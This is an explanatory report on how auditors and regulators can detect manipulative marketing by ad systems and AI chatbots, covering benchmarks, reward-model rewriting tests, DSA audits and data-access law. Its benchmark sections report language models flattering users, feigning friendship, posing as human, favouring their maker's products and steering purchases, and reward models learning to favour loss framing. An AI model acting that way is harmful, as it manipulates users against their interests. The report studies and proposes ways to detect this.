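The Australian Ad Observatory collected over 700,000 ad observations from about 2,000 Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), which uses this data, the project captured personalised ads that outsiders can't get from ad libraries or by scraping. The paper also examines whether someone could infer a person's income, age or political party from the ads in their feed, so donated ads need careful protection.

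In Europe, people can request their personal data from a company under the GDPR and share it with auditors. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) describes this as an established way to audit platforms. For shop emails, volunteers could simply forward what they receive, along with their order history. A month later, an auditor could ask them which purchases they regret, information that none of the other outside methods can provide.

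### Scripted conversations with chatbots

A chatbot has few fixed screens to inspect, so auditors send it prepared messages and classify its answers. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of behaviour and sent them to 14 language models. Three of those models also judged the replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour the prompt was meant to draw out.

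| Behaviour | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% |
| Building a false friendship to keep the user | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as human | 35% |
| Favouring its maker's products | 29% |
| Flattering the user's views | 13% |

DarkBench's prompts deliberately invited manipulation, so the 48% doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. Companies have also replaced the models that Kran and colleagues tested. DarkBench has no category for loss framing, urgency or confirmshaming, and it can't systematically test the private instructions that a company adds to its chatbot, which is where a shop would tell an assistant to mention an expiring discount.

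DarkBench judges a single reply to a single prompt, so it would miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026), which tests longer conversations, argues that static tests differ substantially from how people really talk to chatbots. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models. The models avoided the harmful behaviour under test in only 53.1% of evaluations. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

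ImpactBench also pairs each teenage scenario with an adult one. An auditor could adapt this design to test whether a chatbot tailors its use of loss or regret framing to the user, by keeping the script fixed, changing only the facts about the user, and counting how often the chatbot uses that framing.

Researchers have used controlled comparisons to measure commercial steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues randomly designated a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had people choose from the set. People using ordinary search picked a sponsored title 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People using a chatbot that promoted those titles picked one 61.2% of the time.

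*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) kept the traveller and the holiday package the same and changed only the message. One version came from a model that knew about the travel agent's commission, and the other was a plain list of facts. In 143 paired tests, the model's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points. Language models played the travellers, and Liu chose cases in which a small push could change the decision, so the figure doesn't predict how real customers would behave. The pairing is still useful because an auditor can't tell from a shop's sales figures whether it recommended a better product or described a worse one more persuasively.

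Results can depend on how the auditor phrases a request. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduces that test and reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. An auditor who always asked for tables could therefore fail to detect that a chatbot steers people who chat more casually.

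Users' complaints are a poor substitute for these tests. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script containing dark patterns. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% flagged none. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, even though people didn't flag significantly more replies.

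### Messages written for one person

Every method becomes harder to use when software writes a new message for each customer. Microsoft's Copilot chooses ads using the whole conversation and introduces them with a generated explanation of why they are relevant, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Two people may see the same ad with different introductions, so an ad library that stored only the ad would miss the personalized text.

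Each message goes to only one person, so the auditor can no longer learn much by asking who received it. She has to collect many messages, classify each one and compare how often loss framing appears in different groups. With thousands of messages, she will probably need software to classify them, and its mistakes will make the comparison less reliable.

Suppose the classifier in the 2,000-account audit finds 75% of loss-framed messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others, with the same error rates for both groups. It would report about 302 loss-framed messages among the stressed accounts and 260 among the neutral ones. The measured gap would be 4.2 points instead of 6, and z would be about 2.1 instead of 2.85. If the classifier made more mistakes on one group's messages, perhaps because loan ads use different vocabulary, the audit could show a gap where none exists.

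Automated judges are also weakest on questions of interpretation. *Just Ask for a Table* cites agreement with human raters of about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions for the best model, but below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. "You will lose €16" is easy to classify. "I'd hate for you to look back on this weekend and wish you'd ordered" counts as loss-framed only if the coding rules cover regret, and the software may have written that sentence only once, for a single customer. An auditor can estimate how often such lines appear by repeating the same conversation with hundreds of test accounts, but she would need the company's logs to find out why that customer received one.

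## What auditors can detect with access to the system

An auditor with access to a company's records can see why a customer received a particular message and what that customer did afterwards. Six kinds of record matter most.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Objective | Which results raise the system's score, and whether returns lower it |
| Reward model | Which wordings it scores highly |
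| Experiment logs | How much each message changed behaviour, if people got it at random |
| Message history | How often loss framing went out, to whom and since when |
| Targeting features | Which facts about a person affected the choice of message |
| Returns, cancellations and complaints | Some of the harm that followed |

Auditors need more than any single record. From the software's objective, they may learn that a shop counts purchases and ignores returns, but not whether the software has come to favour warnings about loss or whether those warnings harm customers. Four tests could answer those questions. They borrow from published methods but are still proposals, because there appears to be no published use of any of them on loss framing in a working advertising system.

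### Rewriting messages and comparing scores

An auditor can take loss-framed messages from the logs and have a language model rewrite each one in neutral words with the same facts. "You are about to lose your 20% discount at midnight" might become "The 20% discount is available until midnight". If the reward model gives the neutral versions lower scores, it seems to favour loss framing. Comparing the average scores of loss-framed and neutral messages already in the logs isn't enough, because copywriters may save loss framing for the biggest discounts.

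When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it usually changes others too, such as length, tone or spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) set out to solve this problem in *RATE*. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to make those reviews begin with a consonant. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but the language model had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that correcting the typos had raised the score.

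RATE therefore compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For a message y that was originally loss-framed, the effect of the framing is the average of

r(x, L(N(y))) − r(x, N(y))

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, N makes a text neutral and L makes it loss-framed. Both versions have been through the language model, so corrections that it makes every time cancel out. Suppose a message scores 1.9, its neutral rewrite 1.4 and the version with loss framing restored 1.6. A single rewrite would put the effect of loss framing at 0.5 points, but RATE puts it at 0.2. By the formula that AdLlama's developers used, a lead of 0.2 gives a text a 55% chance of beating its rival.

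The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions and that they affect the score separately from the feature under test. Loss framing could easily break the first assumption, because a language model may add a deadline or an exclamation mark whenever it adds loss framing, and remove them when it makes the text neutral. The result would then include the effect of urgency. The auditor should discard any set of versions in which the price, deadline or stock figure differs, and have people read a sample of the rest.

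In tests where the true effect was close to zero, RATE correctly found almost none, while simple averages gave misleading results. Much of leading reward models' apparent preference for long answers also disappeared with RATE. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for the method cost about $60. Reber and colleagues used it to study length, sentiment, helpfulness and complexity. They caution that it measures only what the reward model scores highly, and that a language model trained on those scores may behave differently.

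An auditor may also not know which appeals to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for them. Its developers took 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for the scores and tested them by rewriting the answers. They found six features that the model might be rewarding wrongly. A similar search of advertising records might turn up appeals to guilt or flattery that nobody had thought to test for.

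### Loss framing across training rounds

If the company has kept older versions of its language model, the auditor can give each version the same 2,000 product descriptions and count the loss-framed ads it writes. Shops write more deadline messages in November, so if the descriptions varied, the auditor could mistake a seasonal rise for something the model had learned. El and Zou made a similar comparison when they counted deceptive sales pitches before and after training, and so did Barro and colleagues when they tracked the word "durable". Both studies, however, used simulated customers.

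Suppose the share of loss-framed ads rises from 2% to 4% over six rounds. Under the A/B test formula, an auditor needs about 1,140 ads from each version to detect that change, so 2,000 is enough. The odds of an ad being loss-framed have roughly doubled, growing by about 13% a round. An appeal that sells 13% better than the others should grow at this rate if the company retrains on ads in proportion to their sales.

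Auditors should compare the share of loss-framed ads among those written with the share among those people saw. If loss-framed ads stay at 2% of ads written but rise to 10% of views, the delivery software is responsible. Auditors also need the record of changes to the model's instructions, because an engineer may have asked for more urgent copy. An increase in loss-framed ads doesn't by itself show that anyone was worse off.

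### Who responds and who returns

An auditor can look for harm by checking whether loss framing makes the people it influences most return purchases, cancel or complain more. Suppose a shop has randomly sent each customer either a loss-framed or a neutral message. The auditor uses half the records to predict which customers respond most to loss framing, then runs the check on the other half. The table gives the results per 1,000 recipients.

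| | Neutral: bought | Neutral: returned | Loss-framed: bought | Loss-framed: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsive fifth | 40 | 4 | 70 | 31 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 4 | 45 | 5 |

Loss framing produced 30 more purchases and 27 more returns among the most responsive fifth of customers, compared with five more purchases and one more return among everyone else. The overall return rate rose from 10% to about 20%, but that figure doesn't show that 27 of the 28 additional returns came from one fifth of customers.

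The shop has to assign the messages at random, as with any estimate of uplift. It also needs separate halves of the data because a model partly learns chance patterns, which would make the responsive group look more responsive than it is.

A strong response to a marketing message doesn't prove exploitation, because it doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off. The customers who respond most to a warning about expiring points may be those with the most points to lose. If purchases rise sharply but returns and regret don't, the message was probably a useful reminder.

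A low return rate doesn't prove that customers are content. A company that makes returns difficult would also have few of them, and people who blame themselves for a purchase tend not to complain.

### Measuring regret with a neutral group

The most direct test of harm is to send a random group of customers only neutral messages, and later ask them and the other customers how they feel about their choices. Both groups should get the same offers at the same times, so that only the wording differs. The test should run for months, because a compulsive buyer's debts may build up over dozens of emails.

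A month after each offer, the company could ask a sample of customers how satisfied they are and whether they would make the same choice again. The sample should include people who didn't buy, because the group that received neutral wording may contain more people who are sorry they missed a discount. The wording also changes who buys, so the auditor should compare regrets per 1,000 recipients rather than per 1,000 buyers.

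In the earlier returns example, each message went to 2,000 people. Five people kept a purchase they regretted after the neutral message, and 15 did after the urgent one. To detect a difference of that size, auditors need about 3,100 recipients per message if every buyer answers the survey, or about 31,000 if one in ten does. A low response rate may also distort the result, since people embarrassed about a purchase may be less willing to discuss it.

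The timing of the survey can affect the answers, because people tend to regret actions at first and missed chances much later. The company should set the dates in advance and survey customers more than once. It should also report results separately for the customers its software sends the most loss-framed messages, because severe harm to one customer in a hundred would hardly affect the average.

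### Why good intentions are not enough

A company could pass a review of its intentions and still fail all four tests. The reviewer might find an objective to raise purchases, a ban on false claims and no email that mentions vulnerable customers. But without anyone making a decision the reviewer could object to, the reward model could have learned from past sales to score loss framing highly, retraining could have made it more common, and the targeting software could have matched it to people who order at one in the morning.

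A manager may also tell copywriters to make people afraid of missing out, and the resulting messages may have no effect on anyone. The manager's instructions would look bad in court, but auditors testing the system would find little harm.

### Audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors all relevant data. That should be enough access for the rewriting test, but auditors have done little testing of this kind.

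In the first round of DSA audits, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on whether Facebook complied with Article 25(1), the ban on manipulative interfaces. According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY declined because the European Commission was already investigating and might have evidence that EY lacked. Holznagel sees no legal basis for skipping provisions under investigation. FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed the risk provisions that the Commission was investigating and reported shortcomings. Several auditors declined to give any opinion on the design of the platforms' algorithms.

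*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of four platforms checked compliance with the ban on using sensitive data to target ads. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to select sensitive categories. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors pointed to contracts that made others responsible for the data. TikTok's auditors tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks could detect software that reached the same people through other clues, such as late-night orders. A one-time check also can't track a system that constantly retrains and runs A/B tests. The paper covers only the public versions of the audit reports, so the confidential ones may describe more thorough work.

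The *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) by KPMG, itself one of the auditors, found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round of audits, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. This is weak evidence of better behaviour, because Solarova and colleagues had noticed that auditors who admitted gaps in their evidence tended to reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of compliance passed. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the audit of Temu, which consumer authorities have accused of using false deadlines, was missing when the second round came out.

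Companies are now publishing their 2026 risk reports under the Digital Services Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these reports don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe.

### Researchers' requests for data

Article 40 of the same Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to consumer protection, so a study of loss framing could qualify. A national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base, decides whether to approve the request.

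Researchers have been able to apply for platform data since October 2025, but the process has been slow. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some about advertising transparency. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own unsuccessful application and draw lessons for future applicants.

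Even an approved researcher may not get the records required for these tests. The Act doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Totals can show how many people clicked on an ad, but the researcher would also need the experiment logs and the reward model's scores.

### What regulators and courts can demand

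The Commission has stronger powers over the same platforms. It can order them to explain how they designed and tested their algorithms, and can inspect their databases. It has begun to use its powers against systems that learn from users' behaviour. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of its feed drawing users into harmful series of similar videos. The case concerns the feed's effects on people, regardless of what TikTok intended, and TikTok can still contest the findings.

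The AI Act gives authorities the widest access to systems it classes as high-risk, including to their training data and sometimes their source code. Most marketing software isn't classed as high-risk, but an authority that suspects a prohibited practice can still demand documents and technical data under the EU's general rules on product checks.

The US FTC can demand documents, data and testimony when it investigates a company. It can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that have companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm.

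Lawsuits can reveal more about one company than any audit has. The High Court's judgment in RTM's case described the bookmaker's prediction models in detail, and the FTC's case against Amazon exposed the company's internal discussions. But this evidence usually appears years after the events, and only if someone can afford to sue.

An authority can compel a company to hand over records, but the company may never have kept old versions of its model or sent messages at random. The test with a neutral group usually requires a new experiment, which a regulator could make part of a settlement.

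### Smaller companies, trade secrets and privacy

Articles 37 and 40 don't cover the shoe shop. They apply only to services that the Commission has designated, normally because at least 10% of the EU's population uses them each month. The list includes Amazon, Temu, Shein and Zalando, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers can't use Article 40 to study other services, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) confirm. A national consumer authority can demand a smaller shop's records if it suspects a breach, but the shop may not have the ones that matter, because the reward model belongs to Meta if the shop buys its ads there.

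Researchers outside the EU have even less access. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. She asks who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers work.

Companies can also object that an auditor would learn their trade secrets. Under Article 40, a platform may for this reason ask the regulator to change a researcher's request, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

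The auditor can run the rewriting test without seeing the reward model, by sending in pairs of messages and receiving only their scores. To check that the company has connected her to the right model, she can include some old messages and compare their scores with those in the logs.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle when auditors test for harm. An auditor can rewrite ads without knowing who received them, but she needs individual records to link messages to returns. The company could replace names with codes, run the analysis on its own computers and release only totals for large groups. Testing whether the software targets compulsive buyers is harder, because someone first has to identify them, and that information may count as health data. Auditors could avoid part of this problem by asking volunteers about their spending, though people in serious trouble may be the least likely to volunteer.

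### Building the safeguard into training

Some researchers want the system itself to avoid harmful influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied software that selects content for users. Software designed to keep people engaged for as long as possible can increase engagement by changing their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

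Their method first uses past records to learn how preferences change, then simulates how a new system would change them. During training, the system earns

r(current) + ν₁ × r(original) + ν₂ × r(natural)

Each r measures how well the system's recommendations suit one of three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those she started with, and those she would have developed if she had seen random content. The constants ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the last two terms. A system that gives a user new tastes and then satisfies them scores well only on the first term.

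| How well recommendations suited | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random content | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowered engagement by about 30% and raised the total by much more. But the system was trained to raise that total, so the increase is weak evidence that users would be better off. All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. They acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

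The method may also miss much of the harm from marketing pressure. A midnight deadline can push someone into a purchase she regrets without changing her tastes. Lowering the system's score when customers regret their choices more often than the neutral group does would match this harm more closely, but that proposal is also untested.

Engineers could instead correct the reward model. RewardExplainer took pairs of answers, rewrote the worse answer in each to include a feature that the model wrongly favoured, and retrained the model to keep preferring the better answer. This made the model less easily swayed by such features. *BiasReducer* (2026) deals with seven features, including length, formatting and confidence. Both methods were developed for general-purpose reward models.

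When a chatbot's reward model favors long answers, its developers want to fix the error, but an advertising model's preference for loss framing may accurately reflect what sells. Correcting it would then reduce the company's sales, so the company has little reason to do so unless a regulator requires it or regret counts against the system's score.
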